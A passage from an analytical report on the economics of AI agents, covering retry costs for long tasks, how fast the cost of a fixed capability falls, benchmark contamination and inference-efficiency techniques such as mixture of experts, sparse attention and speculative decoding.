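The data are not enough to tell which curve is right. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and under it the number of attempts grows even more slowly as tasks get longer. The curves differ most for very long tasks and very high reliability. The task length at which an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time is one-twentieth as long under Hamilton's formula as under METR's. Ord leans slightly towards Hamilton's but considers the true length deeply uncertain.

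All these formulas assume that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, which is often false. Sourati and colleagues found that when an agent had examined the data but given a wrong value, running the same agent again corrected only 9 to 20 per cent of those answers. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 77 tasks, 24 of which no model could solve. Paying for more attempts at such tasks wastes money. The formulas also assume that a failed attempt costs the same as a successful one, but Astra's failures cost more than six times as much as its successes.

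Splitting a task into parts can greatly lower its cost. Under the constant failure rate, the agent with a two-hour horizon needs an average of 64 attempts to complete a 12-hour task, costing $11,520. If someone can divide the task into six two-hour parts and test each one automatically, each part takes an average of two attempts and the whole task costs $360, compared with $1,440 for a person. But someone has to plan the parts and pass on what the agent learned in each. Including the cost of this work, Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour task lowers the agent's cost from 4.3 times that of a person to between one and two times. Some work, such as choosing the overall design of a system, is hard to divide.

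### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from giving people and newly released agents the same tasks and recording the full cost of each. The agents' costs should account for failed runs, discounts for repeated text and the time people spend checking the work. The tasks should range from minutes to weeks, and the agents should attempt each one several times, because a single failure could be bad luck or a sign that the model will never solve the task.

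METR has begun to measure an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the level of spending above which a person gets more improvement for the money than an AI agent does. The measure counts labour and the compute for experiments as well as the cost of running the AI. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The contest is unlike most paid work, though, because every small gain is easy to measure.

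METR (2026) also compares two ways of rating agents. The first measures how well an agent performs with an almost unlimited budget, and the second measures how much it must spend to reach a fixed score. An employer choosing between an agent and a person needs the second measure, with the score set at the level of acceptable work. This measure gives no finite cost for an agent that can't reach that score, so a fair test would have to report how many tasks the agent could not do at any price, as well as the average cost of the tasks it could do.

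## How fast the cost of a given capability falls afterwards

An employer who can't afford a new system can wait for the same ability to get cheaper. The fixed-capability cost, which is the lowest cost of reaching a set level of performance at a given date, has fallen very fast on some tests. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

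Typical estimates are much lower, and they differ. Zhu's index of list prices falls by about 40 per cent a year at constant quality. *The Price of Progress* puts the fall at fivefold to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate about thirteenfold a year in their September 2026 report *The Plunging Price of Thought*.

These differences matter a lot to an employer. The hypothetical general system from earlier costs $187 an hour at launch. With a $60 hourly wage and 0.2 hours of review, it becomes worth using once its price falls to $48 an hour.

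| Estimate | Fall each year | Wait until $187 becomes $48 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, list prices per token | 1.7-fold | 32 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, science questions | 5.3-fold | 10 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, mathematics | 11.7-fold | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 6 months |

The waiting times are based on the assumption that a general system would get cheaper as fast as earlier models did. The top row also depends on the system continuing to use the same number of tokens for an hour of work.

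### Fivefold to tenfold a year

*The Price of Progress* combines Epoch AI's data on how many tokens each model used on three tests with the providers' prices listed on the website Artificial Analysis. The researchers recovered old prices from archived copies of the site, took the cheapest provider's price for each model, and multiplied it by the number of tokens to get the cost of running each test. The data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

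They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(cost) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · logit(score) + *β*₂ · *t*

Here *t* is time in years. The logit of a score is log(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90 to 95 per cent counts as much as going from 50 to 68. The coefficient *β*₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. If it is −1.67 in natural logarithms, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

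The main estimates leave out every model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90 per cent interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

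Leaving out poor-value models probably steepens the trend by itself. Early models have few predecessors that could rule them out, whereas a later model stays in only if it improves on every earlier one in some way. The researchers say the gap between the columns also arises because developers often optimise a model for speed or for abilities that these tests don't measure.

The software test is the closest of the three to paid work, but its result is the least certain. The main estimate uses only 13 price points, and its interval starts at 0.7, which doesn't rule out a rise in costs.

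Epoch AI had earlier found much faster falls, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. It cautioned that the fastest falls had come only in the latest year and might not last. Its figures used the price per token, so they missed the extra tokens that newer reasoning models use. They also covered the first years of a new market, whereas *The Price of Progress* starts later and includes nearly ten times as many models per test. The price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is a fall of about 19-fold a year.

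### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Part of the fall in price comes from sellers accepting lower profits, not from efficiency. To separate this out, *The Price of Progress* looks at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Because many companies can sell the same open model, none can charge much more than it costs to run. The cost of reaching a given score with the best-value open models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold a year in mathematics.

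Hardware accounts for some of the fall in cost, since the cost of a fixed amount of computing fell by about 30 per cent a year. Removing that effect leaves a fall of a little over threefold a year for algorithms, which here include better training data as well as better designs. The rest of the fall among all best-value models is attributed to competition.

| Yearly factor | Science | Mathematics |
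|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Competition can't keep lowering prices at this pace for long, because profit margins can only shrink so far. Without the effect of competition, the cost of a given capability falls about 4.6-fold a year, almost exactly the rate Genewein and colleagues assumed when they projected a steady decline.

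However, the factor for algorithms is very uncertain. For science, the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which compounds over five years to between about ninefold and about 14,000-fold. Among all open models, including those that were poor value, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone should have achieved.

The method also assumes that closed and open developers make the same technical progress. If OpenAI or Google finds a saving that open developers don't know about, the calculation counts it as competition.

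It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a price fell because a model became cheaper to run or because the company accepted a lower profit margin. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, without replacing either model. According to Willison (2026), the company gave much of the credit to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had found ways to spread work across machines and avoid unnecessary steps in computing each token. This is a small example of AI making AI cheaper. But if the new software saved about as much on Terra as on Luna, it would explain only a small part of Luna's cut, and the rest might be a lower profit margin. Alternatively, the software may have saved more on Luna because Luna had more waste to remove. Outsiders would need to know OpenAI's own costs to tell which explanation is right.

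The price cut may also have contributed to the 725-fold fall in cost on GPQA Diamond. If that figure uses Luna's new price, the fall before the cut was about 145-fold.

### New abilities get cheaper fastest

For general systems, the average rates matter less than the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring models. When *The Price of Progress* sorted models by their science scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

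Epoch AI's new report finds something similar over a longer period. It covers five tests with data from 2023 onwards, which Pplware lists as GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, chess puzzles and puzzles about an unnamed game. For each score, Emberson and Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, taking into account how many tokens the model used. Costs fell by 39 to 43 per cent a quarter on the games and by 50 to 52 per cent in mathematics. The average fall was 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to a thirteenfold fall over a year.

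The cost of achieving a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it. At that point, the cost was dropping by an average of 66 per cent a quarter, a rate of about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was dropping by 32 per cent a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. This slowdown is clear in only three of the five tests.

Suppose a general system followed the same path, with the rate slowing evenly on a logarithmic scale. Its cost would fall about 37-fold in the first year and 350-fold over two years, so the $187 system would cost $5 an hour after one year and 53 cents after two. Human review, at $12, would soon be nearly the whole cost. The price of general AI could therefore fall rapidly without a breakthrough like the one Byrnes predicts.

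But the early fall may come partly from the loss of a scarcity premium, the extra that the first developer to reach a new level can charge until a rival catches up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman offer this as one plausible explanation. They did not test it. Buyers benefit from the lower price whatever the cause, but if a single company had the only general system, it could keep the price high for as long as nobody else could build one.

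Emberson and Roodman also compare AI with older technologies. The price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001, and the price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025. They concede that these are market prices of fairly uniform products, while their own series combines many changing services. They have only three years of data, which can reasonably be averaged in several ways, so they warn readers not to treat their figures as exact.

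### Why an average of list prices falls more slowly

The choice of method can change how fast the cost appears to fall. Suppose four models can each pass a test for $10. A year later, those four still cost $10, but a fifth model passes for $1.

| What the measure follows | At the start | A year later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest model that passes | $10 | $1 | 90% |
| The average of all models that pass | $10 | $6.31 | 37% |
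| The original four models | $10 | $10 | none |

The average is a geometric mean because studies of this kind usually compare the logarithms of prices. Only buyers who switch to the new model save money, and those who switch at once save 90 per cent.

Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate follows the cheapest model. Zhu's index is closer to the average, though it also adjusts for differences in quality. It draws on 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and on a capability scale that Zhu estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. Its equation is

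log(price) = *α* + *β* · capability + *δ*ₘ

where *δ*ₘ is a separate number for each month *m*. The change in that number from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. An index that followed only the prices of existing models fell by 7 per cent. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. Buyers gained because newer models did more for about the same price, and the gains came in jumps when cheap, capable models entered the market. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1 in February and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini in September.

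Between January and July 2026, the index rose by an estimated 5 per cent, but the interval runs from a fall of 17 per cent to a rise of 32 per cent, so a moderate decline is still possible. Luna's price cut came on 30 July, probably too late to affect the result. Zhu stopped before August because the source of the prices changed that month. The paper's first version included August and reported a faster fall, of about 52 per cent a year.

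Zhu also followed the cheapest model, so that choice does not explain the whole gap. The lowest price per token fell by only 37 per cent a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57 per cent a year, or 2.3-fold, among those above the 75th percentile.

One remaining difference is that fourteen models already met the lower of these two thresholds at the start, and seven met the higher one, so the steep early fall in price may have been over. Epoch AI's data also go back to 2023, when prices were dropping very quickly.

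Token use could explain more of the gap. A new model may cost as much per token as an old one but reach the old score with far fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. The price per token doesn't reflect that saving. When newer models reason at greater length, counting tokens can instead make the measured fall in cost smaller, as it did in *The Price of Progress*.

Zhu tried to measure the cost per completed task, but Artificial Analysis had recorded token use only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu's index therefore had to assume that each model had always used that many tokens. The index's three versions differ on whether costs rose or fell. For one version, the interval runs from a 46 per cent fall to a more than fourfold rise each year. These results neither establish a decline nor count against one. The data include only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some score in Epoch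 AI's report, so they cannot be used to test Epoch AI's estimate.

The adoption rule depends on the price of the cheapest acceptable model, at least for an employer who can find it and switch to it. Epoch AI's approach therefore suits the rule better than an average of list prices does. But the model has to be as good at the employer's work as it is at the test.

### When a cheap model has only learned the test

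Developers often make cheap models by distillation, which means training them to imitate expensive ones. The cheap models are more likely to fall short in ordinary work if that training concentrates on the kinds of questions found in well-known tests. Contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data, has a similar effect because a model can partly memorize the answers.

Both problems are especially serious for estimates that track the cheapest model. Among hundreds of models, the cheapest to reach a given score is likely to be one whose score overstates its ability. Averaging over the whole market reduces the effect of such cases but doesn't eliminate it.

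A constant exaggeration would not affect the measured rate of decline. If the cheapest model always performed on real work like one that costs a third as much, the measured cost would be three times too low in both this year and last year, so the ratio between them would still be correct. The measured rate would be too fast only if the exaggeration grew. If it grew from nothing to threefold in one year, a measured thirteenfold fall in cost would really be a little over fourfold. Such growth is plausible because developers have had more time to prepare for old tests and have more large models to copy. But it would have to continue year after year to account for most of the measured decline since 2023.

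Zhu found signs of contamination in the benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six of the nine that could be checked behaved differently for models released in different years. This could mean that later models had seen the questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models but changed the price index a great deal, because the index depends on how much better the new models are as well as on which ones are better. Using the scale's best estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much when Zhu included all the benchmarks, but only 1.6 times as much without the six. Models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations over the period either way, but without the six benchmarks that improvement was worth much less money, so the estimated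 fall in the index dropped from 59 to 32 per cent a year. With the more cautious method Zhu had chosen in advance, it dropped from 40 to 29 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

So the slow estimate could also be too fast. The same doubt applies to Epoch AI's report, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may train models for particular tests. It still considers it indisputable that prices have fallen very quickly.

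### Meanwhile, the best results get more expensive

Matching last year's best model has become cheaper, while running this year's best model has become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the best model rose threefold to eighteenfold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

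On the science test, about half of the progress among best-value models coincided with higher spending. If the best-value model scored 50 per cent one year, the trend implies a score of 79 per cent for its successor a year later, but only 66 per cent at the same cost. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents to run on the test could match the score of a $1 model from about three months earlier.

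The rise in frontier cost is less certain than the fall in fixed-capability cost, because only five to seven models set a record on each test. It affects the diffusion of general systems all the same, since the first of them will probably be among the most expensive models of their day. Suppose that frontier cost rises by a factor *a* each year, and that any given ability gets cheaper by a factor *b* each year once someone has achieved it. An ability that arrives one year later then starts out *a* times as expensive, and the additional wait for it to reach a given price, in years, is

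log(*a*)/log(*b*)

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 13, each year of delay in reaching generality adds five months to the wait. If *a* is 18 and *b* is 5, each year of delay adds almost 22 months. Whenever *a* is larger than *b*, ordinary buyers fall further behind the frontier every year, even though what they can already afford keeps getting cheaper.

Neither rate can continue indefinitely. If costs rose eighteenfold every year, a $10 task would cost more than $1 million after four years, and few customers would pay that.

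### Near-Astra results at a fifth of the price

A cheaper substitute can also arrive quickly. Weeks after GPT-6 Astra appeared, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced a model with "near-Astra intelligence" in coding, computer use and professional work. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra.

The cost per task fell by about as much, according to OpenAI's figures in Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*. Sol matched Astra on a software test at roughly a fifth of the cost. On a test of computer use, it came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost. Astra had the highest score on a set of scientific research tasks, but it cost an average of $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol.

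Long-running agents could save even more. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million tokens for text that Sol has already processed, a tenth of Astra's rate. If everything Astra read in the test by Li and colleagues were billed at these rates, reading it would cost about $39 per task with Astra and $4 with Sol.

This is an extreme case of the steep early fall. Epoch AI's average fall of 66 per cent in the first quarter is a threefold drop, and here buyers got a drop of about fivefold in less time. A few weeks is too short a period from which to calculate a yearly rate, however. Customers who needed Astra's last few percentage points still had to pay Astra's price, so the cost of that exact level of performance had not fallen. OpenAI also sets both prices and may have charged a premium for Astra, as the scarcity explanation would predict. Independent tests on unfamiliar work could show a wider gap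 between the two models than OpenAI's benchmarks do.

Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 performs like Claude Fable 5.1 on many tasks and costs less per token than its predecessor, Opus 5.

### The cost of a fixed piece of work

None of these studies tracks the cost of a real job over time. Emberson and Roodman used exam questions and puzzles. Zhu measured prices per token and could not establish what happened to the cost of a task. The software test in *The Price of Progress* resembles paid work, but it included too few models to rule out a rise in costs.

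A better study would choose a set of paid jobs, such as preparing a company's quarterly accounts or reviewing a contract, and keep them secret so that developers could not train for them. Every few months, researchers would find the cheapest system whose work professionals accepted without knowing who or what had produced it. They would record the tokens used each time, since Zhu's data show that researchers can learn little from a single measurement. They would also include failed attempts in the cost. Some jobs should be too hard for any system at the start, because the cost probably falls fastest just after a system first succeeds, and researchers can observe that fall only if they are already measuring.

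They would also have to time the people who check the work. In the earlier example of a task with $30 of compute and $12 of review, a thirteenfold fall in the price of compute cuts the full cost only about threefold, from $42 to about $14. Another thirteenfold fall the next year cuts it to just over $12. Over those two years, AI would get 169 times cheaper as measured by a benchmark, while the employer's cost per unit of labour would fall by a factor of about 3.4.

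## How large a gain new architectures could bring, and how much time it would save

A new architecture can make AI work cheaper only by reducing something providers pay for when a model produces a token. Most of the cost is chip time, which is spent on arithmetic and on moving data through memory.

### What a chip does to produce a token

A model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out the costs for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and rents for about $2 an hour. At full speed, the arithmetic for a million tokens would cost 8 cents.

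But the chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory. They take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. If a provider served one user at a time, a million tokens would cost about $24.

Providers avoid this by serving users in batches. Each time the chips fetch the parameters, they produce one token for everyone in the batch. Suppose a model has *n* parameters of *q* bytes each and serves *b* users at once, on chips that read *M* bytes and perform *C* operations a second. The chip time per token is then the larger of

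*qn*/(*bM*) and 2*n*/*C*

A chip can calculate while it reads, so only the slower of the two tasks counts. Both take the same time at about 300 users, and bigger batches bring no further savings. Real costs are higher because chips also spend time exchanging data and rarely reach full speed. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Erdil estimates 52 cents per million tokens at a good compromise between cost and speed.

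Long texts raise the cost further. To avoid recalculating everything for each new token, the provider stores intermediate results for all the earlier ones, and the chip has to fetch these too. Users can't share these results because each has a different text. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the company's newest model stores 890 bytes per token of context, 1/437 as much as its first. At the first model's roughly 389,000 bytes per token, a text of 100,000 tokens would fill 39 gigabytes. Fetching all of it for every new token would cost about $6.50 per million new tokens on an H100, regardless of batch size.

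### Using only part of the model

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of their many small networks, called experts. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) has 314 billion parameters but uses about 13.2 billion per token, because each of its expert layers uses only 8 of 384 experts for each token.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to measure how much computation mixture-of-experts models save. Their main test compared a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters to an ordinary "dense" model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the computation. The advantage was greater with larger training budgets and with smaller shares of active experts.

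The model needs more memory, however, because it has 17.5 billion parameters in all, nearly three times as many as the dense model it was compared with. Tokens from different users in a batch also use different experts. If experts were assigned at random, a single token in Motif 3 would use 2 per cent of them, but a batch of 200 would use more than 98 per cent, so the chips would have to fetch nearly the whole model. By the formula above, Motif 3 would need about 7,200 users at once, rather than 300, before fetching took no longer than arithmetic. A large provider can fill such a batch, but a firm running its own copy probably can't, and would lose much of the saving.

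The mixture-of-experts design also seems to suit large models better than small ones. *The Price of Progress* found that dense models were still better value at the lowest levels of accuracy, perhaps because an expert below a certain size is of little use.

DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1-Flash, also does less computation on the text it reads. Each token it writes passes through all 40 layers and uses 16 billion active parameters, while most tokens it reads pass through only the lower 20 layers and use 8 billion. This works because the upper layers can build their stored context from the lower layers' output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports performance comparable to that of a model without this shortcut. Agents benefit most because they read far more than they write.

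### Searching and storing less context

A model relates each new token to earlier ones through a step called attention. In its original form, attention uses every earlier token, so the computation per new token grows with the length of the text. Sparse attention uses only some of them. In V4.1-Flash, a small component scores the earlier entries using little computation, and the model uses only the best 512. Scoring a very long text still takes a lot of computation, so one layer in the upper half of the network picks about 16,000 candidates and the layers above it search only those.

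*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter. For the previous generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, uses 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as the older V3.2 at a context of a million tokens. The saving is much smaller on short texts, where attention was never a large part of the arithmetic.

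DeepSeek shrank the stored context by making each entry smaller, combining neighbouring tokens into one entry, and letting several layers share entries. The total size is the size of an entry times the number of entries times the number of layers that keep their own, so these savings multiply. In the new format, a 100,000-token text takes 89 megabytes instead of 39 gigabytes.

However, compression can increase the amount of arithmetic a model does. DeepSeek-V3 stored one short list of numbers per token instead of separate lists for each part of the attention step. Erdil calculates that this quadrupled the arithmetic in attention, enough for arithmetic rather than memory to limit the model's speed on long texts.

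DeepSeek itself describes the loss of quality from its newest compression methods as marginal or negligible, but a model that uses only 512 entries out of a million could still miss a detail that matters in a legal file.

Linear attention goes further by replacing the growing store with a fixed-size summary, which the model updates after each token, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. A fixed-size summary can't keep every detail, which is probably why developers combine linear attention with full attention. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that the developers of one such design, Kimi Linear, got the best results with three linear layers for every layer of full attention. At that ratio, a quarter of the layers still need a growing store, so storage for long texts shrinks at most about fourfold.

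### Using smaller numbers

Storing each parameter in 8 bits rather than 16 halves the time it takes to fetch, and an H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory again but may not speed up the arithmetic. V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits each and multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, which existing chips do no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future chips could do this multiplication a third more efficiently.

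Rounding loses information, so DeepSeek applies it during training to let the model adapt. V4.1-Flash also keeps 8-bit numbers for its record of the most recent tokens, which is more sensitive to rounding. The savings from rounding will run out soon, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

With speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, fetching its parameters only once. The large model keeps the predictions that come before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token. The acceptance rule leaves the probability of every output unchanged, so quality stays the same.

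If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, and the draft is *m* tokens long, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − *a*^*m*)/(1 − *a*)

At an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, a five-token draft yields an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass. Lengthening the draft adds less and less, and at this rate no draft can average more than five tokens per pass.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a better way to draft text for speculative decoding. A drafter that guesses all the positions at once is fast, but where either "of course" or "no problem" would fit, it may produce "of problem". DSpark adds a small component that makes each guess depend on the one before. In DeepSeek's live service, users got their text 57 to 85 per cent faster than with an earlier form of speculative decoding, and the chips' total output did not fall. *TeleChat to Xing4*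 (2026) tested DSpark on another developer's model, which produced 2.7 to 3.8 times as much output per second as it did without speculative decoding.

For a busy provider, though, speculative decoding mostly makes AI faster rather than cheaper. Checking the guesses uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the parameters load, but a provider with many users can fill that capacity by enlarging the batch. Each rejected guess then uses capacity that could have produced a token for another user. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding speeds up Llama 3 70B by 38 per cent but lowers its cost only from 52 to 51 cents per million tokens.

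### Getting the same ability from a smaller model

Distillation produces models with fewer active parameters. These smaller models tend to be more brittle, but Epoch AI gives no figure for how much more.

V4's two sizes give a rough idea of what a smaller model loses, whether or not distillation produced it. V4-Flash uses 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro uses 49 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash has less factual knowledge and trails Pro on the hardest agent tasks. It does about as well on reasoning if it can use more tokens to reason, but that reduces the saving in computation. If Flash had to write twice as many tokens, the saving would shrink from 3.8-fold to 1.9-fold.

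Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash was roughly as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding, with about a third as many active parameters when generating text and a sixth as many when processing input. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data. The finished model still falls short of the largest models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge.

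### Why separate savings do not simply multiply

Each technique reduces only part of the chip time, and the total depends only on whichever is slower, fetching data or doing arithmetic. Suppose that for each token, fetching parameters takes 6 units of time, fetching stored context takes 4, and arithmetic takes 5.

| Change | Fetching | Arithmetic | Chip time per token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
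| None | 10 | 5 | 10 | |
| Stored context cut tenfold | 6.4 | 5 | 6.4 | 1.6-fold |
| Bytes per parameter halved | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1.4-fold |
| Arithmetic cut fivefold | 10 | 1 | 10 | none |
| Both memory savings | 3.4 | 5 | 5 | 2.0-fold |
| All three changes | 3.4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.9-fold |

Multiplying the separate gains would give 2.2-fold in each of the last two rows. The two memory savings together give less than that because arithmetic becomes the slower part. All three changes together give more because the cut in arithmetic, which has no effect by itself, helps once fetching is fast. A developer who announces a tenfold saving in one part of the process may therefore have made tokens ten times cheaper, slightly cheaper or no cheaper at all.

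The compute savings from different improvements to training overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several popular changes to language models one at a time and measured how much training compute each saved. Multiplying the individual savings predicted that all the changes together would cut compute by a factor of 21.7, but they cut it by a factor of only 7.9.

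### Whether progress comes in jumps

An earlier estimate put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced it. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency less than twofold, and the improvement did not seem to depend on how much compute the developer used.

The larger exception was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. In small experiments, it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach modest performance and a twenty-ninth to reach better performance. Extending these trends gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. The other exception was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between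 larger models and more data, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets.

The researchers can account for a 3,360-fold gain in total. The two exceptions make up 88 per cent of it, measured in logarithms so that each doubling counts equally. With very small training budgets, the total gain over the period may have been only about 20-fold, which is less than chips improved in a decade.

These results conflict with the view of Genewein and colleagues that algorithmic gains came mostly from many small changes, but they are not conclusive. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation, and a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better. The results also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which many small improvements could account for. Still, they weaken Hanson's argument that large innovations add little to the total.

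Even so, much of the transformer's advantage appeared only as developers spent more on training, so it did not make AI hundreds of times cheaper at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same point to AI systems that do AI research. If better algorithms help mainly at large scale, a sudden leap in algorithms achieves little until developers have enough compute to use it. Such algorithms are also hard to spot, because they may look unimpressive in a small test. By contrast, the algorithm that Byrnes expects would have to work well on very little hardware.

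A gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by a smaller factor. Suppose a new method reaches the same result with a hundredth of the training compute. If the reduction is split evenly between model size and data, each shrinks about tenfold, and processing a token takes about a tenth of the arithmetic. On long texts, the transformer needs more memory to run than the LSTM did, because it replaced the LSTM's fixed-size summary with a store that grows with the text. Sparse and linear attention are partly attempts to undo this increase.

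### How much time a jump saves

If costs fall by a factor *g* each year, they fall by *g*^*t* in *t* years. A one-off gain of *G* is worth the time that the trend would have taken to deliver it, so *g*^*t* = *G*, which gives

*t* = ln *G* / ln *g*

The table uses three yearly rates from the last section: Epoch AI's thirteenfold for the total fall in price, threefold for algorithms alone, and 1.4-fold for hardware, the rate that would remain if algorithms stopped improving.

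| One-off gain | At 13-fold a year | At 3-fold a year | At 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 months | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 11 months | 2.1 years | 6.8 years |
| Hundredfold | 1.8 years | 4.2 years | 14 years |
| Thousandfold | 2.7 years | 6.3 years | 21 years |

A jump in efficiency therefore saves the most time when little else is improving. Under the fastest trend, even a thousandfold jump saves less than three years.

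An employer may gain less time than the table shows, because a jump can't save more time than the employer would have had to wait. The price of the hypothetical general system described earlier only has to fall 3.9-fold, from $187 an hour to $48, for the system to pay for itself. A hundredfold jump would shorten that wait by about 6 months if prices were falling thirteenfold a year, or 15 months if they were falling threefold. For a task that needs $4,000 of compute, the price has to fall 83-fold, so the same jump would save 1.7 years at the faster rate or 4 years at the slower one.

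The formula also assumes that the trend continues at its old rate after the jump. A breakthrough might instead use up savings that developers would have found anyway. If a hundredfold jump left nothing more to discover, algorithmic progress at threefold a year would have reached the same level in 4.2 years.

Adding every new technique to the trend would also double-count some gains, because the threefold annual rate in *The Price of Progress* already includes mixture-of-experts designs and distillation. Developers need the equivalent of a tenfold gain about every 25 months to stay on that trend, and only a gain beyond that would bring general AI sooner.

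A software gain can take effect quickly because it applies to every suitable chip already in a data centre. If a new design needs a hundredth of the chip time, the installed chips can do a hundred times as much of that work without anyone building another factory. Some improvements don't require a new model. Cheng and colleagues' DSpark, for example, can be added to a finished model without changing its parameters. New forms of attention usually take longer to introduce. DeepSeek, for instance, trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start.

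Some chips lack the memory for a large mixture-of-experts model, and others gain nothing from 4-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's 4-bit context store does not need 4-bit arithmetic, because the chip converts the numbers to a more precise format before using them.

### What would count as a revolution

V4.1-Flash shows how much room for improvement current methods leave. At a context of a million tokens, eliminating the extra arithmetic that long texts require would save only about a fifth of the total. Most of the rest comes from the model's 16 billion active parameters. At 100 tokens a second, these require about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, already far below the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a human brain. Cutting the arithmetic per token another hundredfold would leave only 160 million active parameters, and Epoch AI suspects that models below some minimum size can't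 be good general agents.

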